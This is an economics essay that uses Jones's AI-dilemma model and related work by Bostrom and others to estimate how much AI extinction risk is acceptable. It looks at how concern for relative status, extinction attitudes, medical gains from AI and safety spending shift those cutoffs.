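The difference form has a bigger gap between individual and social curvature. If average consumption is 1, someone at the average has c − 0.5c̄ = 0.5, and raising only that person's consumption by 1% increases this difference by 2%. With γ = 2, the individual curvature is therefore 4, while the social curvature is 2. The low cutoffs of 2.6% and 3.8% thus apply to people who are very averse to risk in their own lives.

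We can instead give every formula an individual curvature of 2 today and see what follows for society. The last column shows by how many percent the VSL would rise today if everyone's consumption rose by 1% (own derivation, α = 0.5):

| Formula | Social curvature | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption | Rise in the VSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference form | 1 | 24% | 100% | 1.1% |
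| Ratio form | 1.5 | 5.7% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| Separate status term | 3 | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.1% |

The difference form, which gave low cutoffs before, now gives by far the highest. The acceptable risk for 10% growth ranges from 1% to 24% across the three formulas, even though they all describe people with the same attitude to their own consumption, the same α and the same VSL.

The formula matters because it converts individual curvature into social curvature. Once we know the social curvature, and if it stays constant as people get richer, the choice of formula makes no further difference. For example, if social curvature is 2, all three formulas give 2.6% and 3.8%. In the ratio form, a social curvature of 2 requires an individual curvature of 3.

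### Evidence on the choice of formula

Most evidence on the curvature of utility comes from individuals. Johansson-Stenman and Sterner list studies that put it between about 1 and 3. One found 2.5 to 3 for people who own shares and 1 to 1.2 for people who own bonds. Another, with a large sample, found a mean above 3 but a median of 0.9. Even if economists agreed on a number, they would still have to convert it into a social curvature.

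Johansson-Stenman and Sterner use a more general formula that covers both the difference and ratio forms. One parameter, which describes how easily people trade their own consumption against other people's, is 0 for differences and 1 for ratios. In 2013 they knew of no estimates of it. Their definition of social curvature suggests that researchers could estimate it by offering people a gamble over their own income, and then the same gamble over everyone's income at once. People with ratio preferences and an individual curvature of 2 should be somewhat more willing to gamble for everyone than for themselves, and people with difference preferences much more willing.

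Existing surveys about relative income do little to show whether people compare consumption by ratios or by differences. The Costa Rican students' answers gave similar values of α whether the researchers assumed ratios or differences. Hopkins describes a study by Brown and colleagues that tested whether people care about their rank or about how far they are from others. A model with both fitted best, but the study didn't test differences against ratios. Rank doesn't change when everyone's consumption rises by the same percentage, so a concern for rank that is added to the value of consumption works like the separate status term.

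Share prices don't settle it either. Shares have historically earned much more than safe assets. Abel found that "catching up with the Joneses" preferences can produce a gap as large as the one in American data, but so can habit formation, in which people compare their consumption with their own past. If habit explains the gap, we can't use share prices to infer how people compare themselves with others.

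As income rises, α stays constant in the difference and ratio forms. With a separate status term and γ = 2, α rises from 0.5 today to 0.67 when everyone's consumption has doubled, and to 0.91 when consumption has risen tenfold (own arithmetic). The evidence that α rises with income favours the separate term, but Johansson-Stenman and Sterner call it inconclusive. They also cite Omer Moav and Zvika Neeman, who argue that poor people can be especially concerned with status.

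The difference form works poorly for poor people. At an α of 0.5, it gives no sensible utility for anyone who consumes less than half the average, because c − 0.5c̄ is then negative. With γ = 2 and the constant that fits the wage evidence, someone at 54% of the average would be indifferent between living and dying (own arithmetic). The surveys in Ghana and Kenya, however, found that poor people put a substantial value on their lives, though they may compare themselves mainly with neighbours who are also poor.

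The history of the VSL is the most useful evidence, because it shows what happens when nearly everyone gets richer. In the table above, only the ratio form's prediction falls within Costa and Kahn's range of 1.5% to 1.7%. This supports the ratio form only weakly, because their estimate has problems and because each formula's prediction would change with a different individual curvature.

We can also use the historical estimate without choosing between the ratio and difference forms. If α is constant, the percentage rise in the VSL equals social curvature plus (1−α)/v. With α = 0.5 and v = 6, Costa and Kahn's range implies a social curvature of 1.42 to 1.62, compared with 1.33 to 1.53 without status. The cutoffs are then (own derivation):

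| Model fitted to the historical VSL | Cutoff for 10% growth | Cutoff for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison | 9.7% to 14.3% | 15.5% to 25.0% |
| α = 0.5, difference or ratio form | 4.6% to 6.7% | 7.4% to 11.8% |

When both models are fitted to the same history of the VSL, status cuts the acceptable risk roughly in half, even in the ratio form. The reversal came from holding the curvature of individual utility fixed with and without status, which implies two different histories for the VSL. I would put more weight on the comparison that matches the history, because the planner is choosing growth for everyone, but it is only as reliable as the one historical estimate it uses.

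### Using the same curvature for extinction

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner warn that the standard formula uses a single number, the curvature of utility, to represent both a person's willingness to shift consumption between years and humanity's willingness to risk its existence. They see no obvious reason why these attitudes should go together. Like Jones, they use the formula anyway, but they ask readers to treat the results with caution.

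They suggest using a more general kind of utility, Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, in which aversion to risk and willingness to shift consumption over time can vary separately. This would help with the problem they describe, but it wouldn't by itself separate individual from social curvature, because a person with such preferences could still compare their consumption with other people's.

Growiec and Prettner also think humanity may be less willing to risk extinction than individuals are to risk death, since other people's children can replace those who die one at a time. They propose to allow for this with a higher discount rate. That makes sense for a danger that continues year after year, but for a one-time risk it can raise the acceptable risk instead of lowering it. In their results for a curvature of 1.5 and 30% growth, raising the discount rate from 0.2% to 3% increases the acceptable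 risk of immediate extinction from 0.08% to 0.28%.

harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, tries another approach and gives the size of the population a curvature of its own. If AI brings infinite consumption and raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when welfare is proportional to population. It is 36% with the logarithm of population, and 8% with a still more curved function. The 36% is hard to interpret, because the calculation sets today's population to 1. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so a population that never grew would have no value at all.

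The level of utility a model assumes can matter even more than the curvature. The 0.28% cutoff in *The Economics of p(doom)* is far below anything in Jones's paper, although the curvature is only 1.5 and AI raises growth to 30% a year. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption and don't fit the level of utility to wage evidence. Their published cutoffs imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5 and about 47,000 years at a curvature of 2 (own arithmetic).

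Workers' choices between pay and safety suggest that v is closer to 6. With v = 6 and their other assumptions unchanged, the cutoff is 16% instead of 0.28%. Adding status with α = 0.5 leaves the cutoff at about 16% if individual curvature stays at 1.5 in the ratio form, and lowers it to 9% if social curvature stays at 1.5 (own arithmetic).

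## Evidence on whether survival is valued by comparison

Most of these cutoffs assume that β, the share of a person's loss from dying that exists only because others live on, is zero. No published study seems to have measured β. The nearest evidence comes from surveys on whether people want to be safer or healthier than others, and from experiments on how much worse people think it is for everyone to die than for most people to die.

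### Safety and health compared with income

Surveys on relative position usually offer a choice between two imaginary worlds, like the societies that the Costa Rican students compared. In a version about lifespan, you could live to 80 in a world where others live to 75, or to 85 in a world where others live to 90. If you choose to live to 80, you give up five years to outlive other people. Someone who finds the two worlds equally good has a degree of positionality for lifespan of one third, because five more years of their own life exactly offset 15 more years for everyone else (own arithmetic).

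*Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005) found that health and safety were among the least positional things it asked about. This supports Frank and Sunstein's assumption that people compare safety less than income. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the result to correct an earlier complaint that Frank's book *Luxury Fever* offered no evidence that the activities Frank wants to tax cause more wasteful status-seeking than those he wants to subsidise. The post also quotes a study by Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, who surveyed a random sample of Swedes and found that income and cars were highly positional on average, in contrast to leisure and car safety. Of these, car safety is the closest to the risks of death used to estimate a VSL.

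The Costa Rican students in Alpizar and colleagues' study fit this pattern less well. They cared most about relative position for houses and cars, less for income, and less again for holidays and insurance. But their concern was considerable even for holidays and insurance, which economists usually treat as non-positional. The insurance result poses a problem for Frank and Sunstein, because people buy insurance for protection and can't easily see how much of it others have, so if they still compare it, they may also compare their safety.

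Insurance pays out money, though, so students who want better cover than other people may just want to be richer than them after a misfortune. The study's design may also have raised the figures. According to *Mea Culpa*, Solnick and Hemenway found in a 1998 survey that students made more positional choices than university staff, and that people made more of them when choosing for their child. Both effects could apply to the Costa Rican students, who were choosing for a grandchild.

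People also seem to compare bad things less than good ones. In Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 survey, respondents cared more about their relative position for restaurant meals and neighbourhood playgrounds than for unpleasant dental work and potholes. In *Standing in Others' Shoes*, Akay, Karabulut and Terzioğlu (2019) asked 307 students at Istanbul University to choose a society for a future grandchild. On average, 52% chose the society where the grandchild would have a lower income but a better relative position, and 56% made the equivalent choice for the value of a luxury car. When the choice concerned something people want less of, such as working hours, the share was 39%.

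A risk of death is a bad thing, so people should judge it mostly by its absolute size. But they might give more positional answers if a researcher described the same risk as a chance of survival or as extra years of life. Akay and colleagues also found that students who scored higher on a test of empathy cared more about relative income and cars, but less about relative working hours and poverty. They had predicted this because they expected empathy with people who suffer to lead to compassion rather than rivalry. If that carries over to death, empathetic people would take little comfort in others dying too.

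Evidence on health is more limited. Daniel, van Exel and Chorus (2023) report in *Self-interest, positional concerns and distributional considerations in healthcare preferences* that Solnick and Hemenway found limited positional concern for health and that Wouters and colleagues (2015) found none, but that both studies used small, unrepresentative samples. They also point out that asking people to choose between two worlds can make those who dislike inequality appear to care about status. Suppose you can earn $50,000 while others earn $40,000, or $60,000 while others earn $90,000. You might choose $50,000 because you want to be ahead, or because the gap between you and others is smaller.

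Daniel and colleagues ran an experiment with 3,092 people in the United States and Britain. Participants imagined a disease that would reduce their health until they received treatment. In each of 15 choices, they compared two treatment plans. Each plan showed what share of patients would wait for each length of time, from 3 to 15 weeks, and marked the participant's own wait. About half of the participants chose for a close relative or friend instead. The researchers estimated how far three motives explained the choices: a shorter wait for oneself, a better position relative to other patients, and a lower average wait for everyone.

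The average wait, people's own wait and their relative position all mattered, and relative position mattered least. Among Britons choosing for themselves, the weights were 0.49 for the average wait, 0.34 for their own wait and 0.15 for relative position. For Americans, they were 0.27, 0.19 and 0.19. These weights can't be converted into a degree of positionality, because the model records which plan was better in each respect but not by how much. They also depend on which motives the model includes. When the researchers left out the average wait, the weight on relative position fell almost to zero for Americans choosing for themselves and became negative for the other groups.

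This experiment is the best evidence that people compare their health care with other people's, but a waiting list is an unusually competitive setting. Treating one patient earlier can delay another's treatment, whereas making one driver's car safer needn't make anyone else's more dangerous. The experiment also found little or no sign that people dislike being behind others more than they like being ahead, the asymmetry that could make comparisons harmful overall.

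*Peer effects in health valuation* reviews evidence that people rate their health partly by comparing it with that of others their age. A woman of 80 may call her health good because it is good for her age. But she might value better knees just as much if her friends' knees improved too.

Surveys that ask people to compare their own lifespan with other people's are hard to find. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016), in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public*, mention an earlier survey in which 60% of people chose a lifespan of 80 years, the shortest on offer. They found that people were far more likely to want much longer lives if they could be sure of good health. A survey in Singapore, *Life aspirations, risk-benefit perceptions, and public acceptance of candidate gerotherapeutic medications*, also asked how long people would want to live if they could stay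 in the best of health forever. These surveys measure how much people want to live, but not whether they would want it less if others lived longer or died sooner.

### Why relative safety is not β

Concern for relative safety, which is distinct from β, also affects the value a planner should put on a year of life. Suppose 20% of what a worker will give up for a safer job comes from not wanting to be in more danger than other people. That part disappears when everyone becomes safer together. With v = 6 and α = 0.45, a planner considering a safety rule for everyone should then value a year of life at 6 × 0.8/0.55, or 8.7 years of consumption, instead of 10.9 (own derivation).

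The same deduction applies to extinction, since everyone faces the same risk. Any reduction for β would be separate. The surveys on safety and health can't show how large that reduction should be, because they all describe worlds where other people are alive.

### How bad people think extinction is

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked 257 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Of these, 213 people (83%) ranked no catastrophe best and everybody dying worst. They were then asked which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or that between 80% and everybody dying. Only 23% thought the second difference was greater, a view that Schubert and colleagues describe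 as finding extinction uniquely bad.

Other participants saw different versions. One version reminded them to consider the long-term consequences and pointed out that humanity could recover if some people survived. Another promised that any survivors' descendants would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. In a third, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, and in a fourth it killed zebras. The researchers repeated the study with Americans, and repeated parts of it with Oxford students and with people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, with the number who answered the question in brackets:

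| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% (213) | 19% (144) | 37% (65) | 86% (28) |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% (193) | 39% (147) | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% (215) | 67% (157) | 77% (82) | 95% (37) |
| Sterility | 47% (208) | 29% (153) | – | – |
| Zebras | 44% (221) | 35% (159) | – | – |

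Schubert and colleagues think the figures in the first row are low because people focus on the immediate victims, and a catastrophe that kills 80% already has most of the victims that extinction would have. Otherwise, the low figures might suggest that dying matters less when everyone dies.

The answers help to limit the possible values of β. If a person who dies while others live loses 1 unit, the average loss per member of the population is 0.8 units in the 80% catastrophe and 1 − β in extinction. Extinction would therefore be the smaller loss if β were above 0.2. Most people ranked extinction as the worst outcome, which suggests that β is below 0.2.

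But people may also count the loss of humanity's future. If this adds F units per person, the loss from extinction is 1 − β + F per person. Ranking extinction worst means only that F − β is greater than −0.2. Judging the step from nobody dying to 80% dying as the greater one means that F − β is less than 0.6. The most common pair of answers therefore fits a β of 0 with an F of 0.3 and a β of 0.5 with an F of 0.8 equally well (own derivation). F can't be estimated separately from these data and then subtracted, because a short reminder about the long term doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

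The people with the highest β may also be missing from the table. Someone who thought death much less bad when everyone dies, and who cared little about humanity's future, would rank 80% dying as worse than extinction. The researchers asked the follow-up question only of people who gave the expected ranking, which left out 17% of the British group and 34% of the Oxford students who saw the version without a prompt. Some of those people may have had a high β, but others may have thought that survivors' lives would be miserable or that the world would be better without humans.

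More recent surveys asked people for their reasons. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two American samples (185 and 251 people) and one Chinese sample (143). Between 66% and 70% of people said that extinction in the next 100 years would be bad, between 7% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. Most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone alive and caused great suffering. Many were probably judging the outcome as outside observers and not reporting what they themselves would lose, since it is hard to believe that over a fifth of them were indifferent to dying in such a catastrophe.

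The American participants most strongly endorsed three reasons from a list of why extinction might be bad: the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who die. The first two apply to extinction but not to separate deaths. They would make β negative for people who feel them as personal losses, as Scheffler's argument suggests, but a planner could also count them separately, as part of F.

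Participants in the larger American sample also ranked eight problems by importance. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and reducing the risk of car crashes came last. Car crashes kill people a few at a time, so this ranking doesn't suggest that people care less about deaths that happen together. But it is weak evidence, because the question didn't make the two risks equal. The median participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5%.

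### A survey that could measure β

The simplest approach would be to ask people how much they would pay to avoid the same personal risk of death when it falls on them alone and on everyone at once. If a woman would pay $1,400 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk that only she dies, and $1,120 to avoid the same risk of dying along with everyone else, β appears to be 1 − 1,120/1,400, or 0.2.

It is hard to decide whom the $1,120 should protect. If it protects everyone, her answer includes what she would pay to save other people. If it protects only her, she would be the sole survivor of the catastrophe, which she may not want. Asking everyone to pay for shared protection is also a problem, because nobody loses standing when everyone pays. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, she would be willing to pay $1,400 × 0.8/0.5, or $2,240, if everyone else paid it too. A researcher who compared this with the $1,400 would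 conclude that β was −0.6 rather than 0.2 (own arithmetic).

These problems mostly disappear if everyone pays the same tax, and the tax protects everyone, in every version of the question. Researchers could assign people at random to one of three versions. In each of them, everybody in the world has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year unless the tax goes ahead, and the only difference is who dies together:

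- **Separate deaths:** about 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people die in unrelated accidents.
- **Whole towns:** each town of 100,000 people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing everyone, so about eight of the world's 80,000 towns are wiped out.
- **Everyone:** there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that all 8 billion people die, and otherwise nobody does.

The expected number of deaths is the same each time, and everyone faces the same risk, so differences between the answers should reflect how people feel about dying together.

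The version with towns is included because it doesn't put humanity's future at risk. Suppose people would accept an average tax of $2,800 to prevent separate deaths, $2,520 to save whole towns and $3,500 to save everyone. Comparing separate deaths with extinction gives a β of −0.25. But the tax for towns is 10% lower than for separate deaths, which suggests that people mind death a little less when their neighbours die too. It also suggests that concern for humanity's future hides this effect in the case of extinction (own arithmetic).

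The town version is flawed too, because it would miss any comparison with people elsewhere, who would still outlive the victims. Losing the whole town could also make death worse for someone who hoped that local people would carry on their work. The tax for towns would then understate the effect of comparison.

The survey would also have to check that people respond to the size of a risk. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to be society's top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it was 9.5% among people who had first considered a risk to a single city of a million people. If people haven't thought about how much larger one catastrophe is than another, they might accept only a low tax to prevent extinction even if β is low. Researchers could double the risk for some participants and see whether they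 accept roughly twice the tax.

A survey of this kind can be useful without being large. Suppose the standard deviation of the answers equals their average, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level. They would need only about 63 people for each version if β were 0.5, but about 2,260 if it were 0.083, the value that follows from treating the dead as people who consume nothing. With about 250 people for each version, as in the British study by Schubert and colleagues, they could detect a β of 0.25 or more (own arithmetic).

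## When the benefit of AI is longer life

The cutoffs so far apply to an AI that makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. Relative-consumption preferences change those cutoffs so much because they reduce the value of higher consumption, the only benefit such an AI brings. But an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year might also help cure cancer and heart disease, and a patient gains from recovering whether or not other patients recover too.

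Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption adds less and less to utility, whereas a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI. If m is the yearly risk of death from ordinary causes and δ is the yearly risk of extinction, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ+m)T), which depends only on the sum of the two risks. Jones (2025) repeats in slides from November that only the total risk matters.

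### Halving mortality

In Jones's second model, 1% of people die each year without AI. He considers an AI that halves this to 0.5%, which lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%. With a curvature of 2,

welfare = 7/(0.01 + m) − 1/(0.01 + m + g).

Without AI, welfare is 325, as before. With 10% growth and halved mortality, welfare is 466.7 − 8.7 = 458, so the cutoff is 1 − 325/458 = 29.0%. With infinite consumption and halved mortality, the cutoff is 1 − 325/466.7 = 30.4%. The cutoff for 10% growth without the medical gains was only 4.9%.

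For the difference form with α = 0.5, the 7 becomes 13. Welfare is then 625 without AI, 858 with 10% growth and halved mortality, and 866.7 with infinite consumption and halved mortality, so the cutoffs for the two AI cases are 27.2% and 27.9% respectively (own arithmetic). Status concerns nearly halve the cutoff when AI brings only consumption, but lower it by only about two percentage points when AI also halves mortality.

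The next table separates the two benefits. In the column for medicine alone, AI halves mortality but consumption still grows at 2% a year (own arithmetic, except that Jones reports the first and last figures in the top row):

| Degree of positionality, α | 10% growth alone | Medicine alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 25.8% | 29.0% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 25.1% | 25.5% |

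Even if extra consumption were worthless, the cutoff would be 25%. A constant yearly benefit of 1 is worth 50 when discounted at 2% and 66.7 when discounted at 1.5%. A 75% chance of 66.7 is worth the same as a certain 50, and this equality holds however much a year of life is worth. Status concerns therefore cannot lower the cutoff below 25%.

The more people care about relative consumption, the more the case for taking the risk depends on medicine rather than wealth. At an α of 0.5, faster growth adds less than two percentage points to the risk that medicine alone would justify. Someone who favours a 20% risk for the sake of abundance would have to explain why the AI will also save lives.

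This result depends partly on the curvature of utility. With logarithmic utility, wealth remains valuable enough for status to matter, and an α of 0.5 lowers the cutoff for growth and medicine together from 59% to 48%. In the ratio form with a curvature of 2, concern for status raises the cutoff slightly, from 29.0% to 29.8% (own arithmetic).

The two risks are also directly comparable only if a death from cancer is as bad as a death in an extinction. If dying along with everyone else were 20% less bad for each person, the 27.2% cutoff would rise to 31.8%. If it were 20% worse, the cutoff would fall to 23.7% (own arithmetic). Longer life for everyone would also be worth less if people judged their lifespan against other people's, although the surveys suggest that people compare themselves with others less on health than on income.

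### How much longer people might live

Jones's model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age, so halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In reality, adult death rates roughly double with every eight years of age. Halving them at every age would give a 60-year-old the current death rate of a 52-year-old, and would add only about eight years to a typical life. To double life expectancy, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing. Curing one disease after another would achieve much less, because people saved from one would soon face the others.

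In this example, a 40-year-old would live to 80 without AI and to 88 with it. They discount the future at 1% a year, have a curvature of 2, and care only about their own life. If AI also brings 10% growth, the cutoff is 19.5% without status concerns and 16.7% with an α of 0.5 (own arithmetic). Even eight extra years can justify a large risk for this person, and status concerns have a greater effect than before because consumption makes up more of the benefit.

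Jones also treats an extra year at 150 as worth the same as one at 50, apart from discounting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He therefore also uses a formula in which each extra year adds less value the longer a person already expects to live. The formula raises total discounted years of life to the power 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Applying it to Jones's halving of mortality lowers the 25% cutoff from medicine alone to 19% (own arithmetic).

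### Getting the same medicine later

The most questionable assumption is that, without AI, mortality would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary research would eventually halve it anyway, AI would only bring the gain forward. The table shows how the cutoff for 10% growth and halved mortality depends on how soon mortality would halve without AI (own arithmetic, using a curvature of 2 and the difference form):

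| When mortality would halve without AI | Cutoff with α = 0 | Cutoff with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 29.0% | 27.2% |
| After 50 years | 19.8% | 17.9% |
| After 20 years | 12.3% | 10.4% |
| After 10 years | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Immediately | 4.3% | 2.3% |

Status concerns lower the acceptable risk from AI more when there are better alternative ways to reduce mortality. The reduction is about 6% if only AI could halve mortality, but more than a fifth if ordinary medicine could do so within ten years. Narrow AI systems for drug discovery might also provide some of the medicine without the full risk.

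AI might lower death rates only slowly. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of human-level AI would do so quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. Some of these delays could persist with more advanced AI. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks machines can't yet do are weak links that hold back growth. He adds that these weak links may bring the dangers sooner, since damage to one of them can do great harm. If the AI halved mortality only 20 years after its launch, and nothing else would do so, the cutoff would fall from 29.0% to 22.6%, or from 27.2% to 20.6% with status (own arithmetic).

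A society could also postpone the AI while researchers make it safer. Suppose the risk is 20% today and ten years of work would halve it. Since 20% is below Jones's cutoff of 29.0%, launching today gives higher expected welfare than never launching (366 versus 325). But waiting ten years and then launching at a 10% risk gives 394 (own arithmetic). Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. In a 2024 extension of Jones's model, Tom Houlden allows for such pauses and for growth without AI, and finds that they weaken the case for accepting high risks.

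In Jones's model with halved mortality, a ten-year delay that removed the danger entirely would be worthwhile only if the initial risk were above 5.8%. Concern for status, with an α of 0.5, lowers this threshold only slightly, to 5.2%, because most of what people lose by waiting is the chance to live longer (both figures are own arithmetic).

### Discounting and future people

If consumption is ignored, the cutoff from medicine has a simple form (own derivation):

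cutoff = fall in yearly mortality / effective discount rate without AI.

In Jones's baseline, the cutoff is 0.5%/2%, or 25%. A planner who discounts the future at 3% a year on top of mortality would divide by 4% instead and get 12.5%. With 10% growth included, the cutoff at that discount rate is 17.8%, or 15.3% with an α of 0.5 (own arithmetic). Heavier discounting makes medical gains count for less because most of the extra years of life come late.

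Reducing the effective discount rate to 0.55% lowers the cutoff when AI brings only infinite consumption. When AI also halves mortality, the same reduction raises the cutoff above 90%, even with a curvature of 3, which Jones calls a surprise. The simple formula gives 0.5%/0.55%, or 91%, and an α of 0.5 changes Jones's result by only about a tenth of a percentage point (own arithmetic).

The figure is so high partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant. Lower mortality then makes the population grow faster forever, and the planner counts the welfare of all the extra people. In Jones's second example, the number of births per year is constant instead, and AI doubles people's lifespan. The population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%. If AI extended lives from 80 years to only 88, the same reasoning would give a maximum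 of 1 − 80/88, or about 9% (own arithmetic).

Both examples again assume that the medicine would never come without AI. If mortality would halve anyway after 50 years, the cutoff of more than 90% would fall to 22% (own arithmetic, with a curvature of 2). The cutoff would be as high as 22% only because 50 years of faster population growth would make every later generation larger. In the example with a fixed number of births, a planner who didn't discount would accept no extinction risk, because getting the medicine 50 years sooner has a limited benefit and extinction would forfeit an unlimited future. Concern for future people supports the gamble only if AI permanently increases how many people live or how long they live.

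### Bostrom on people alive today

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He argues that a world without superintelligence isn't safe for existing people either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

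In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence reduces everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. Launching increases expected lifespan if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means the risk must be below 97.1%. If people gained only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33.3%. A smaller gain therefore changes the answer far more than any plausible value of α does in Jones's model.

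These cutoffs apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety work keeps reducing the risk. At first, 2.5% of people die per year of waiting. If the launch has a 20% chance of killing everyone, only 80% of those people would have survived it, so a year's delay is about as bad as a two-point increase in the risk of the launch. Safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year lowers that risk by about two points in the first year. Since the loss and the gain are almost equal from the start, the best wait is only 8.1 months. With an initial risk of 50%, it is 9.4 years. Discounting future years at 3% lengthens these waits to 2.6 and 11.3 years.

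Bostrom expects safety work to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system. So in many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. A medical breakthrough that didn't come from the AI would justify waiting longer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a launch 50 years from now might make sense, because most of them could expect to live to see it.

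Bostrom's model has no term for relative consumption, but status could matter through the quality weight it gives each year of life, which may be higher after superintelligence arrives. If life becomes twice as good, the best wait before launch falls from 11.3 years to 6.7, assuming an initial risk of 50% and the same discounting and safety progress. If half of that improvement disappeared because everyone else gained it too, the wait would be 8.0 years (own calculation from Bostrom's formula), so status would delay the launch by a little over a year.

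Bostrom mentions comparisons of lifespan in a footnote about the "fair innings" view in medical ethics. On that view, people who die before reaching a normal age have been cheated of their fair share of life. He notes that if living to 500 became normal, a fair share would presumably rise to 500 too. He doesn't use this idea in his calculations.

The old, the sick and the poor gain most from an early launch, while healthy young people lose less by waiting. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours launching sooner. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found it worrying that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

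### Paying to reduce the risk

Status matters much more when people can pay to make AI safer. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, takes it for granted that AI will be developed and asks what share of income a society should give up for safety. His rough formula is

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of remaining life,

where s is the share of income spent and the last term is measured in years of consumption. Jones assumes that spending 1% more reduces the risk by at least 0.01%, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these gives 1.8%.

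In his full model, spending can become less effective as it rises, and no amount of money can remove more than half of the risk. In a draft from January 2025, the best level of spending was 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if a life was worth $5 million instead of $10 million. These figures exclude any value placed on future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to people who don't yet exist.

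In Jones's model, people care only about their own consumption. If α is instead 0.5 and β is zero, Frank and Sunstein's argument applies, so the planner's value of life, measured in consumption, doubles and the rough formula gives 3.6%. In the full model, the best share rises from 15.8% to about 23% of GDP (own calculation, using the difference form and a curvature of 2).

The same α lowers the acceptable risk by less than two percentage points when AI halves mortality, but raises the justified spending on safety by almost half. Launching AI for its medical benefits trades one chance of survival against another, so the value of consumption hardly matters. Safety spending trades everyone's consumption for everyone's survival, as a workplace safety rule does, so the value of consumption matters much more.
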